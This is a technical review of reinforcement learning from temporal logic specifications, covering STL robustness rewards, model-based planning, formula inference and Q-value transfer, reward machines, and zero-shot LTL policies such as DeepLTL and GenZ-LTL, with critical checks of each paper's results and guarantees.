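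The baseline agents received robustness as their reward and saw either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a summary from a recurrent network. On the easier task, the agent trained with the reward machine soon reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the baselines were competitive only on the Fetch robot arm. On the harder task, the reward-machine agent came close to 1 and the baselines did much worse. A version of the reward machine that treated predicates as true or false satisfied the formula about as often, but usually with smaller margins. The results are averages over five training runs, and the comparison doesn't include TGPO.

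The paper misprints two definitions. It gives the robustness of "and" as the larger of the two values, and it defines the central area as x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2, which no position satisfies. The list of clocks could hold 50 entries in the experiments. Once the list is full, the machine discards any new entry, and the agent loses reward as a result.

Two other designs from 2026 also try to give a reward before the run is over. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the final robustness, whatever happens next. After step 2 of the five-step example, the "always" part can't end above 0.2, and the "eventually" part can't end below −1.5. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bases the reward on a spatiotemporal tube, a time-varying region that the signal should stay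 inside.

### Planning with a learned model

All of these methods train a policy for one particular formula. Kapoor and colleagues instead learn how the environment responds to actions and bring in the formula only when the agent has to act. Their method has four steps:

1. They run a simulator with random actions and record every transition. They collected 2,000 trajectories each for a car in a valley and a robot arm, and 400 for each of two driving tasks.
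2. They train a neural network to predict the change in the state from the current state and action. The network gives one prediction, not a range of possible outcomes.
3. At each step of a run, an optimiser called CMA-ES proposes many sequences of H actions. The network predicts where each sequence would lead, and the robustness of the predicted trajectory is its score. CMA-ES then shifts its proposals towards the sequences with the best scores and tries again.
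4. The controller carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real next state and plans again from there.

CMA-ES is an evolutionary method, so it needs only scores, not gradients. For the car in the valley, it tried 1,000 sequences of 50 actions in each of two rounds, which requires 100,000 predictions for every action the car takes. The long horizon helps because the car has to back away from the goal to gather speed, and the benefit of doing so would not appear within a few steps.

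| Task | Formula | Horizon H | Mean robustness | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | always: cart within 0.1 of the centre, pole within 12° of upright | 10 | just under 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car in a valley | eventually: position above 0.4 | 50 | 0.047 ± 0.001 | depends on the track |
| Fetch robot arm | eventually: all three coordinates within 0.1 of the goal | 10 | 0.067 ± 0.006 | 0.1 |
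| Cruise control | eventually always: gap to the next car between 15 and 50 | 2 | 7.68 ± 5.47 | 17.5 |
| Parking | eventually: both coordinates within 0.02 of the spot | 5 | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 0.02 |

The results are averages over 30 runs, and all are positive. The cart also consistently collected the full 200 points of its standard reward, although the planner never used that reward. The scores can't be compared between tasks, because parking's 0.017 is 85% of the highest possible value, while cruise control's 7.68 is only 44%.

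### How much do the scores establish?

A controller can have a positive mean robustness and still violate the formula in some runs. If the cruise-control scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of 7.68 and a standard deviation of 5.47, about 8% of runs would violate the formula. Kapoor and colleagues describe the robustness as consistently positive, so the real distribution probably has a different shape, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this. For the robot arm, they report success in every run. If that refers to the same 30 runs, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.905 with 95% confidence.

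For the car in the valley, they write that the controller reaches the standard reward threshold of 90, but the table gives 89.06 ± 4.57. With 30 runs, the standard error would be about 0.8, so the true average could be above or below 90.

The cruise-control formula, ◇□(15 < gap < 50), has the weakness that Alur and colleagues pointed out for ◇□p. On a finite run, only the last step counts, so the formula's robustness is the margin at that step. A run in which the car almost hit the one ahead and then dropped back could score as well as one that kept a safe gap throughout. The planner has the same weakness. Since H is 2, it evaluates only the predicted gap two steps from now. It replans at every step, so in practice it keeps aiming for a safe gap, but □(15 < gap < 50) would have measured whether the gap stayed safe throughout the run, which is what matters to a passenger.

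The rule for "and" also compares quantities in different units. In the cart-and-pole task, the score is the smaller of two margins, one a distance and the other an angle. Suppose the cart is 0.05 from the centre and the pole leans 11°. With the angle in degrees, the margins are 0.05 and 1, so the score depends only on the cart. In radians, the second margin is 0.017, so the pole determines the score. The unit therefore affects which action the planner chooses, although the formula means the same thing. Dividing each margin by its largest possible value would remove this dependence on units.

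The network's single prediction also causes a problem in noisy environments. Suppose one route has a predicted clearance of 0.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and another has 0.15 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The planner chooses the first because its predicted robustness is higher. But if the errors are normally distributed, the first route leads to a collision 16% of the time and the second only 0.1%. Kapoor and colleagues found the single prediction accurate enough on their tasks and speculate that this is because the noise doesn't change over time.

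Finally, the planner has no memory and scores only the predicted future from the current state. Given ◇A ∧ ◇B, a robot that has visited A and moved on would plan to visit A again, because the scored trajectory no longer includes the first visit. None of the five formulas reveals this problem, since each concerns a single goal or a condition to maintain. For ordered tasks, the planner would need a record of progress, such as an automaton state.

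### Later work on planning with STL

Meng and colleagues note that model-based methods put fewer restrictions on the formula, but that prediction errors build up over long horizons and sampling action sequences may become impractical when a robot has many joints. Kapoor's later work with Mizuta, Kang and Leung, *STLCG++* (2025), offers an alternative to sampling. It makes robustness differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how to change each point of a trajectory to raise its score. It lays out copies of the signal in one large array and masks the entries outside a given time interval.

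Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor (2024), in *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning*, apply STL formulas to trajectories from a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. They report 74.3% higher satisfaction than their baselines. As a relative figure, this could describe a rise from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 87%. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, propose specifying behaviour with embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent its inputs.

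### Can the same model serve a new formula?

Kapoor and colleagues train their model without using the formula. The network learns only to predict what happens when the agent takes an action, so a designer can replace "park in spot 3" with "park in spot 7, and never drive over the kerb" by changing the score that the planner maximises. A Q-table or Q-network can't be reused so directly, because its values are estimates of future reward for one formula. But the planner has to search again before every action, whereas a trained policy needs only one network evaluation per action.

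Kapoor and colleagues mention this advantage in their introduction, describing learned dynamics models as independent of the task. Their experiments don't test how well a model works with a second formula, since each environment has only one formula and one model.

The model can be reused for a new formula only if it predicts every quantity the formula refers to. A parking model that tracks only the car, for example, can't be used to avoid pedestrians. The environment must also behave as it did when the data were collected, and the data must cover the states that matter for the new task. Random pushes soon topple a pole, so data collected that way include few examples of a cart travelling a long way with the pole upright. If a new formula requires that motion, the planner has to rely on predictions where the network has the least data, and it could choose a sequence of actions because the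 model wrongly predicts that they will satisfy the formula.

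## How can a formula inferred on one task speed up learning on another?

A dynamics model carries over to a new formula because it contains nothing about the task. Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, instead reuse knowledge about the task itself. Their agent infers a formula from its successes and failures on a source task, rather than being given one. It then looks for a similar formula on a target task and copies Q-values over from the source task.

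Their main example is a robot on a 9 × 9 grid. In the source task, the robot must reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time steps and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 steps. In the target task, the regions are elsewhere and the stay lasts 5 steps. The robot knows neither the regions nor the rules. At step 40 it receives a reward of 100 if it has completed the task and −10 if it hasn't.

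Xu and Topcu express such tasks in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), whose operators carry time intervals. They use a fragment in which every interval is bounded and "until" does not appear. The formulas their method inferred were

source: ◇[1,15] □[0,4] green ∧ ◇[21,39] yellow

target: ◇[5,18] □[0,5] green ∧ ◇[24,39] yellow

In the target formula, the robot must begin a five-step stay in green at some point between steps 5 and 18, and be in yellow at some point between steps 24 and 39.

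### Inferring a formula from successes and failures

The robot first trains on each task for 10,000 episodes with ordinary Q-learning. It succeeds in 46 episodes on the source task and 19 on the target task. For each task, Xu and Topcu label the successful episodes as desired and 200 randomly chosen failures as undesired, then search for a formula that separates the two groups.

The search builds a decision tree. Each node tests its runs with one simple formula and sends those that satisfy it left and the rest right. These formulas have the form ◇p, □p, ◇□p or □◇p, or the negation of one of these, where p means that the robot is inside some rectangle. For each form, the time intervals and the sides of the rectangle are set by particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate settings towards the best found so far. The node keeps the formula with the highest score. A branch ends when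 at least 95% of its runs have the same label, when it reaches a maximum depth (2 in the experiments), or when no free time window remains for another test.

Each path from the root to a leaf with mostly desired runs gives a conjunction of test results, and the formula joins these conjunctions with "or". If the root tests φ₁, its left child tests φ₂ and its right child tests φ₃, the formula might be (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃).

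Within a conjunction, the time windows must not overlap. In the target formula, the stay in green ends by step 18 + 5 = 23, and the window for yellow opens at step 24. Xu and Topcu call this *sequential disjunctive normal form*. It lets the robot work on one part of the formula at a time, but can make the formula stricter than the task. A robot that starts in the green region could finish the real task within about ten steps, but a visit to yellow before step 24 does not count toward satisfying the formula.

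A formula must classify at least 95% of the labelled runs correctly, but it can meet this threshold on the target task while rejecting more than half of the successes. The task has 219 labelled runs, of which 200 are failures and 19 are successes. A formula may therefore misclassify ten runs, and all ten could be successes.

### Why vague formulas score lower

With so few successes, many formulas separate the runs equally well. Xu and Topcu therefore score each candidate by the share of runs it classifies correctly plus a weight λ times its *information gain*,

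I(φ) = −log P(φ) / L

where L is the length of a run and P(φ) is the probability that a random run satisfies φ. In the experiments, every possible run is equally likely before the inference begins. Learning that φ holds rules out the runs that violate it and multiplies the probability of each remaining run by 1/P(φ). The logarithm of this factor is −log P(φ), and dividing by L gives the gain per step.

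A formula that every run satisfies has P = 1 and a gain of 0. For L = 40, a formula that half of all runs satisfy has a gain of 0.017, and one that a thousandth of them satisfy has a gain of 0.173. (A formula that no run satisfies gets 0 by definition.)

The weight λ was 0.01, so even the gain of 0.173 adds only 0.0017 to the score, while one misclassified run out of 219 lowers it by 0.0046. A formula would need to be about 85 million times rarer to make up for one more mistake. In effect, the information gain affects the choice only between formulas that classify the runs equally well.

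This choice still matters. With λ set to 0, inference on the target task produced a vaguer formula, which shortens the stay in green to four steps and widens the yellow rectangle to span x = 0 to x = 8. The more informative formula places the rectangle between x = 4 and x = 7. Every run that satisfies the more informative formula also satisfies the vaguer one.

### When do two tasks match?

Two formulas are *structurally equivalent* if they have the same number of parts and the same temporal operators in the same order. Their regions and times may differ, so the two formulas above are structurally equivalent.

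To test a target task, Xu and Topcu keep the operators of the source formula and fit new regions and times to the target runs. If the best fit classifies fewer than 95% of the runs correctly, they try two copies of the structure joined by "or", then three, up to a size limit. The target task is *logically transferable* from the source task if any of these attempts reaches 95%, and otherwise they transfer nothing.

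The test compares only the outlines of the tasks. Visiting a charger and then an office has the same outline as visiting the office and then the charger. The test also ignores walls and traps between the regions. Xu and Topcu acknowledge that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer and propose measuring the degree of similarity in future work.

### Q-learning with clocks in the state

The robot needs to remember its progress and the time, so Xu and Topcu translate each conjunction into a *timed automaton*, which has clocks as well as states, which are called locations. A transition can require a clock to be above or below some number, and can reset clocks to zero.

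For the target formula, the four locations correspond to looking for green, staying in green, looking for yellow, and having finished. Clock c₁ runs from the start of the episode. Clock c₂ starts when the robot enters green and shows when five steps have passed. The *extended state* combines the robot's cell, the location and both clock values. Q-learning then works as usual on extended states, and the reward still comes from the environment.

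If each clock takes values from 0 to 40, there are 81 × 4 × 41 × 41 = 544,644 extended states, although many can never occur. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard reduction that treats all clock values above the largest number in the clock's conditions as the same. Since c₂ matters only up to 5, it would need seven values instead of 41, shrinking the table to 92,988 extended states.

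Roy and colleagues study hand-written reward machines with clocks. Their agent also learns from clock values it didn't experience, much as Shao and Kwiatkowska's agent learns from other automaton states. This raised returns in simulated taxi and frozen-lake tasks.

### Copying one Q-value by hand

After Q-learning on the source task, the transfer fills in the target table before training there begins. For each extended state of the target task, it does the following:

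1. It finds the part of the formula that the robot still has to satisfy, and the region in that part.
2. It finds the corresponding source region, and the source cell whose position relative to that region's centre is most similar.
3. It takes the corresponding location and, for each clock, the nearest value of the corresponding source clock.
4. It copies the Q-values of all actions from the resulting source state.

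Suppose the target robot has finished its stay in green and now has to reach yellow. It is at cell (2, 2), facing towards larger x, with c₁ at 36 and c₂ at 26. The target's yellow region covers x from 4 to 7 and y from 1 to 2, so its centre is (5.5, 1.5). The source's covers x from 7 to 8 and y from 5 to 8, so its centre is (7.5, 6.5).

The robot's position relative to the target centre is (2 − 5.5, 2 − 1.5) = (−3.5, 0.5). Adding this to the source centre gives (4, 7), a cell in the source grid. The location is "looking for yellow" in both tasks, and the clocks match exactly.

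In the source task, a robot at (4, 7) must go straight three times to reach x = 7 by step 39, with no steps to spare. Xu and Topcu give a slip probability of 0.04 for going straight. If any slip makes the robot miss the deadline, it succeeds with probability 0.96³, or about 0.885, and the expected final reward is 0.885 × 100 − 0.115 × 10 = 87.3. The reward comes with the fourth action from now, so discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces it to 87.3 × 0.99³, or about 84.7. A robot that turns instead is certain to be late, so its expected discounted reward is −10 × 0.99³, or about −9.7.

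The target table therefore starts with 84.7 for going straight and −9.7 for turning. The true value of going straight is a little higher, because the target's yellow region is only two cells away, but the robot already prefers the correct action before its first episode with the new table.

The match is worse in other parts of the grid. For yellow, the matching source cell is 2 further along in x and 5 further up in y. Six of the nine target rows therefore match the top row of the source grid, including the rows of the green region, where the robot begins its trip to yellow. The values copied there are for a robot already near its goal, so they are too high. For the green regions, the shift in y is 2.5, so two source cells are equally close and the algorithm has to pick one.

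### How much training did it save?

Xu and Topcu compared four methods on the target task, running each ten times. Their baseline was Q-learning with the robot's last five states as memory.

| Method | Mean episodes to the optimal policy | With data collection on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Last five states | 834,590 | 834,590 |
| Vague formula (λ = 0) | not reached in 2 million | not reached |
| Inferred formula | 13,850 | 23,850 |
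| Inferred formula and transferred Q-values | 2,220 | 12,220 |

The last column adds the 10,000 episodes that produced the labelled runs. The reported 2,220 episodes can't include them, and I assumed the 13,850 don't either.

 For the baseline, data collection is simply the start of training.

Without data collection, the formula makes learning about 60 times faster, and the transferred Q-values make it another 6 times faster. With data collection, these factors fall to 35 and 2.

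Training on the source task would also add 23,850 episodes if it took as long as learning the target task with a formula. Each transfer saves 11,630 episodes, so the total savings would exceed the episodes used for source training only with the third target task. A designer who needs the source policy anyway gets the savings with almost no extra work.

The baseline is also weak. Its memory of five states spans only four time steps, so it can't show whether a stay of five steps is complete. A six-state memory or a simple step counter would have been a fairer comparison.

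The inference also needs successful episodes, which Q-learning must first find by chance. It found 19 in 10,000 episodes. If a longer task succeeded by chance once in a million episodes, collecting 19 successes would take about 19 million episodes.

In the second case study, the robot earned a reward of 100 for each step in a green region but had to keep returning to a blue one. Breaking this rule ended the episode with a reward of −800. The source task used a 5 × 5 grid with one blue region and a limit of 8 steps between visits. The target task used a 7 × 7 grid with two blue regions and a limit of 10 steps, and the robot had to return to the same blue region every time. The inferred formulas were

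source: □[0,25] ◇[0,8] blue

target: □[0,40] ◇[0,10] blue₁ ∨ □[0,40] ◇[0,10] blue₂

The target formula consists of two copies of the source structure, so the tasks passed the test. With either the baseline or the vague formula, the robot did not reach the optimal policy in 2 million episodes. With the inferred formula, it first passed a total reward of 1,000 after 1,540 episodes on average, and transferring Q-values cut this to 610. But it needed about 6,000 episodes to reach the optimal policy with or without the transfer, so the transfer sped up early learning without shortening the whole training.

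One possible reason is that the algorithm lines up only the blue regions, because the formula mentions no others. The copied values can help the robot obey the rule, but they also reflect where the green regions were in the source task. If the green regions lie in a different direction relative to the blue ones in the target task, the robot has to unlearn part of what it copied.

Both case studies use small grids, low noise and the same three actions in the source and target tasks. Xu and Topcu designed each pair of tasks to be similar, so the results don't show how often tasks that arise in practice would pass the test, or how much a poor match would slow learning.

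### What happens if the formula is wrong?

Transfer changes the starting point for Q-learning but adds no guarantee about the policy it eventually learns. In the first case study, the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to complete the task, because the reward always arrives at step 40. A policy with success probability p has an expected return of 0.99³⁹ × (110p − 10), so discounting can't favour a fast policy over a reliable one. This follows from the reward and the deadline, so it also holds without transfer.

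Q-learning can find that policy only if the extended state records what the robot needs to remember. The vague formula doesn't meet this condition. Its automaton treats a stay of four steps in green as complete, so a robot that left after four steps can later be in the same extended state as one that stayed for five. The Q-table has the same entry for both, although only the robot that stayed for five can earn 100 without going back to green.

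A formula that is too strict does less harm here, since the reward comes from the environment and not from the formula. The strictness would matter more if a designer rewarded the agent for satisfying the inferred formula. Any guarantee would then apply to that formula, and a policy could satisfy it with probability 1 while failing at the real task.

Badly matched Q-values can slow learning even when the formula is right. The robot tries actions whose copied values are too high and corrects those values, but it avoids actions whose values are too low and corrects them only when it happens to explore. Copied values could be too low if, for example, the target map has a gap in a wall that was solid in the source.

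### Revising the task model during training

Xu and Topcu infer their formula once and suggest alternating between inference and learning as future work. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) alternates between the two using a reward machine, which reads labels and outputs rewards. The agent keeps a guess at the machine and a Q-table for each of the machine's states. Whenever an episode's rewards differ from those the guessed machine predicts, the agent saves the episode as a counterexample. It then infers the smallest machine that agrees with all the counterexamples and continues learning with it.

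In one experiment, a car had to cross a residential area without knowing the traffic rules. It had to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads, and it was not allowed to stop at intersections on priority roads. It received a reward of 1 only if it arrived without breaking a rule. The car sometimes arrived and got no reward, which soon provided a counterexample to a machine that rewards every arrival. The agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two baselines still received almost no reward after 2 million.

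Xu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that each episode has at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of states in the environment and |A| the number in the true reward machine. For a grid of 108 cells, the size they used in an office task, and a machine with four states, this is about 3 × 10³³ steps. Their episodes in that task had 1,000. Finding the smallest machine is also computationally hard, so the experiments used a faster method that doesn't always find it. Xu and colleagues say that the guarantee no longer holds with this method, although the policies usually still converge to optimal ones.

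When the machine changes, the agent keeps the Q-table of any old state that is equivalent to a new one. Two states are equivalent if they give the same rewards for every future sequence of labels. If both machines describe the rewards correctly, equivalent states have the same optimal Q-values. The agent can therefore copy Q-values between them without matching regions by distance, but only within one environment. Xu and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) extends their algorithm to agents that are uncertain which labels hold.

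### Transferring values through the automaton

If two environments share the same automaton, an agent can transfer values without comparing their maps. Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2023), in *Automaton Distillation*, train a teacher network in one environment and average its Q-values over all the experiences that belong to the same automaton transition. A student in another environment then learns from a mixture:

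β × teacher's average + (1 − β) × usual Q-learning target

The weight β is 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of times the student has trained on that transition. It falls to one half at n = 693 and to 1% at about n = 4,600. Singireddy and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to the optimal values if β goes to 0 and the usual conditions hold. Their experiments use neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

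One task shows why the teacher's experience is useful. The agent must bring home either one diamond or ten pieces of gold, but it can mine the diamond only after collecting wood and 30 pieces of iron. The automaton tracks the gold but not the iron, so the diamond looks like the shorter route. Planning on the automaton alone would favour the diamond, while the teacher's Q-values reflect the time needed to collect the iron.

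The students learned faster than the baselines on three 10 × 10 grids, averaged over 20 trials. They also learned faster than agents starting from scratch in continuous versions of the tasks, although the teacher had trained on a 7 × 7 grid. These comparisons don't count the teacher's own training. The teacher's averages are also less detailed than the values that Xu and Topcu copy for each cell, because all moves with the same label from the same automaton state share one number. The teacher can therefore help the student choose between gold and diamond, but it is little help in reaching either.

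The method needs the same objective in both environments, and someone has to supply the automaton for that objective. Singireddy and colleagues expect it to work when the best policies in both environments take similar routes through the automaton. *RLAF* (2025) claims that transfer through a shared automaton reduces the number of samples at least in proportion to d₂/d₁, the ratio of the dimensions of the new and old state spaces. Its argument is informal and assumes that the student only has to learn how features of its environment correspond to automaton transitions, but the student must also learn how to bring those transitions about.

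Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, both infer the reward machine and transfer it. Their agent moves among coloured checkpoints and might have to visit all the yellow ones before going to a goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each set of yellow checkpoints visited so far, so two checkpoints require 4 states and six require 64, not counting the final state. The machines in *FORM* can have transition conditions such as "all yellow checkpoints visited", so the same machine works for any number of yellow checkpoints.

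They inferred a machine on a task with two yellow checkpoints and reused it on tasks with four and six. Each machine state has its own policy. The policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints continued training from its old weights, while the policy for going to the goal stayed unchanged. The learning curves rise clearly faster than when training from scratch. The agent still has to remember which checkpoints it has visited, so its state includes one bit for each. The shorter machine makes inference easier, but with six checkpoints the policy still has to handle all 64 combinations of these bits. These machines also have no clocks, so they can't express the timed stay in green.

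Other recent work relaxes what the agent must observe to infer a machine. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers agents that see only part of the state, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts from raw state trajectories, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with noise. Even with a correct machine, an agent that transfers Q-values or policy weights usually has to train again on each new task, unless its policy takes the formula as an input.

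## Can one policy carry out formulas it was not trained on?

An agent can attempt a new formula *zero-shot*, meaning without further training, if its policy takes a description of the task as an input. The policy is first trained on many different tasks, and a designer then gives it a formula that was not among them.

One way to build such an agent is to train a library of skills, such as reaching the kitchen without entering the hall, and chain them to follow a path through the new formula's automaton. The alternative is to train a single network that takes as input the environment's state and either the formula or a representation of its automaton.

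### Chaining skills along an automaton

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, give each skill two conditions: one that holds while the skill runs and one that holds when it finishes. For a new formula, the agent does the following:

1. It builds the formula's automaton and lists the paths from the current state to the accepting state.
2. It takes the first transition on each path and looks for skills with matching conditions.
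3. It runs the matching skill that scores highest in the current state of the environment.
4. If the automaton hasn't changed state, it discards that skill and tries the next best.
5. If no matching skill is left, it reports failure.

A skill learned for ¬hall U kitchen can therefore be reused for any formula whose automaton has a transition with the same conditions. But each skill is learned only for its own goal, so given ◇(blue ∧ ◇green), a robot may head for the nearest blue zone even if another blue zone is right beside a green one. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) call such behaviour myopic in *DeepLTL*.

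In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options*, Xu and Fekri (2022) make each skill depend on the subgoals still to come. In each training episode, their agent draws several random sequences of subgoals and practises the one it expects to do worst on. According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method covers only a fragment of LTL that excludes conjunction and tasks that go on forever.

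### Giving the formula to the policy

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) train one policy that takes the whole formula as input. A graph neural network processes the formula's syntax tree, in which each operator is a node linked to the parts it applies to. After every step, a procedure called LTL progression rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done, so the formula serves as the agent's memory. For example, when the agent enters a green zone, ◇(green ∧ ◇magenta) becomes ◇magenta.

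The experiments draw tasks from sets of up to about 10³⁹, so the agent can train on only a tiny share of them. The network also has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean. Vaezipoor and colleagues speed this up by pretraining it on formulas before training it in the environment. Their method doesn't work for tasks such as □◇user. After every visit to the user, the agent must still visit again, so the formula never reduces to "true" and the agent never receives a reward.

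### Sequences of what to reach and avoid

DeepLTL extracts instructions from the formula's limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) and gives those to the policy instead of the formula. A depth-first search lists every path from the automaton's current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. For each step of a path, from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁, the program collects two sets:

- the reach set Aᵢ⁺, which contains the label sets that move the automaton from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁;
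- the avoid set Aᵢ⁻, which contains the label sets that move it from qᵢ to any other state.

Label sets that leave the automaton in qᵢ belong to neither. The path becomes a *reach-avoid sequence* (A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻) and so on.

For example, in an environment where coloured zones never overlap, the formula (¬blue U green) ∧ ◇magenta requires the robot to reach green before it touches blue and to visit magenta at some point. The automaton has four states besides failure, and it stays in its current state when the robot is outside all the zones.

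| State | Still to do | On blue | On green | On magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | both parts | failure | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁ | magenta | q₁ | q₁ | q₃ |
| q₂ | green before blue | failure | q₃ | q₂ |
| q₃, accepting | nothing | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

Two paths lead from q₀ to q₃, so there are two sequences.

| Sequence | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Green first | reach green, avoid blue and magenta | reach magenta |
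| Magenta first | reach magenta, avoid blue and green | reach green, avoid blue |

The green-first sequence forbids magenta in its first step only because magenta leads to a state off the path, even though the robot could still finish the task from there. Jackermeier and Abate found such rules too restrictive, so they keep a label set in the avoid set only if it would lower the agent's estimated value by at least 0.4.

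The agent chooses between the sequences using a value network it learned in training. Completing a sequence earns 1, breaking an "avoid" condition earns −1, and γ is 0.998 for this kind of environment. Suppose the green-first sequence always succeeds but takes 400 steps. Its value is 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.45. Suppose the magenta-first sequence succeeds after 100 steps in 90% of runs and hits blue after 50 steps in the rest. Its value is 0.9 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ − 0.1 × 0.998⁵⁰, or about 0.65. The agent therefore goes to magenta first, although going to green first is more likely to satisfy the formula. When it reaches magenta, the automaton moves to q₂ and the agent chooses again.

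Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off deliberately. They discount every step because they want the agent to finish quickly, and they say the resulting policies need not have the highest satisfaction probability.

### Training on random sequences

The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences, never on formulas. It receives one sequence at the start of each episode and earns the rewards described above. The network converts each label set into a vector and sums the vectors within each reach or avoid set, so their order doesn't matter. A recurrent network then processes the steps from last to first, ending with the agent's current step. Another part of the network combines the result with the agent's observations and chooses an action.

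The sequences become harder as the agent improves. In LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters that each appear twice, the agent begins with single steps such as "reach a, avoid b". Once it succeeds 95% of the time, the sets get larger, and then the sequences get longer. Sequences in the last stage have three steps, each with up to two label sets to reach and three to avoid.

For a formula such as □◇blue ∧ □◇green, the sequence alternates between blue and green forever, so DeepLTL cuts it off after a fixed number of visits to an accepting state. The agent continues past that point because it builds a new sequence whenever the automaton changes state. For ◇□blue, the sequence begins with an ε-transition, and once the agent takes it, the avoid set contains everything except blue.

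### How often does DeepLTL succeed?

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu, Mao and Zhu that learns to reach single propositions and plans a route through the automaton. Besides LetterWorld, they used ZoneEnv, where a robot steers between randomly placed coloured zones, and FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping regions. The table shows the average success rate over the five or six complex test formulas in each environment.

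| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| FlatWorld | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL's successful runs were also about a third shorter than GCRL-LTL's. Success rates differed most in a test designed to require caution. The robot had to reach a green or yellow zone before touching a blue one, and the layout made yellow safer. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%.

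A new formula can require sequences that the agent has already practised. ZoneEnv has only four colours and training sequences of up to two steps, so the agent may have practised much of what a test formula requires. In a harder test in LetterWorld, DeepLTL succeeded 95% of the time on chains of six reach-avoid steps, twice as long as any in training. It also reached 98% on a formula whose automaton has 656 states. But it succeeded only 82% of the time on ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ ◇g), which looks much simpler. That formula requires the agent to avoid five letters at once, on a small grid where letters fill about half the cells.

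For tasks without an end, Jackermeier and Abate counted completed cycles. On □◇blue ∧ □◇green, DeepLTL averaged 4.16 per episode and GCRL-LTL 3.14.

### What does a guarantee over many formulas promise?

Jackermeier and Abate also prove a bound for policies trained with eventual discounting, which discounts only visits to accepting states. Let ξ be a probability distribution over formulas. The policy with the highest average return over ξ satisfies

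best average satisfaction probability − its average satisfaction probability ≤ 2 · ln(1/γ) · O

O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy can make in runs that violate their formula. If O is 10 and γ is 0.999, the policy's average satisfaction probability is within about 0.02 of the best.

A bound on that average still allows complete failure on some formulas. If ξ is uniform over 1,000 formulas, the policy could meet the bound and still fail every time on 20 formulas that another policy would always satisfy. This couldn't happen to an agent with a separate optimal policy for each formula, because a similar bound would then apply to every formula in ξ. But a single network shares its weights among all formulas, so training may worsen its performance on rare formulas to improve it on common ones. The theorem also doesn't cover formulas that ξ never produces.

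The theorem also doesn't cover the policies in the experiments. Their training discounts every step, uses random sequences instead of formulas drawn from ξ, and relies on an algorithm that isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. A designer can estimate how often a policy satisfies a new formula by testing it in a simulator, provided that a finite run can settle whether the formula holds.

Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that take an encoding of an automaton as input. They show that automata-conditioned reinforcement learning is PAC-learnable and give a method for learning encodings that preserve optimal multi-task policies. Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem still applies to ◇h, which a simple finite automaton can express. Without further assumptions, the PAC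 result therefore can't guarantee a nearly optimal satisfaction probability for such tasks in every environment.

An earlier method from the same group, RAD-embeddings, did about as well as DeepLTL on small automata in Jackermeier and Abate's tests. On two automata with 15 and 19 states, it succeeded in about 65% of runs, while DeepLTL succeeded in 92% and 94%.

### Solving one subgoal at a time

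In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that reading ahead is a disadvantage, because long sequences differ from those the agent trained on. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal, which consists of one label set to reach and a set to avoid. It also treats the avoid set as a constraint instead of a penalty. A second value function estimates the worst future violation, and the policy is trained to keep this estimate at or below zero.

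In ZoneEnv, the robot has a distance sensor for each colour. GenZ-LTL gives the network only two sets of readings, one for the zone to reach and one that combines all the zones to avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then become the same task for the network, so it has far fewer cases to learn.

On four long formulas in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time and DeepLTL 87%. On four long formulas in LetterWorld, the rates were 95% and 76%. The LetterWorld comparison is less certain than it looks because, on four shorter formulas that appear in both papers, DeepLTL averaged 99% in its own paper but 87% in the tests by Guo and colleagues. They ran every policy deterministically, which may explain part of the difference.

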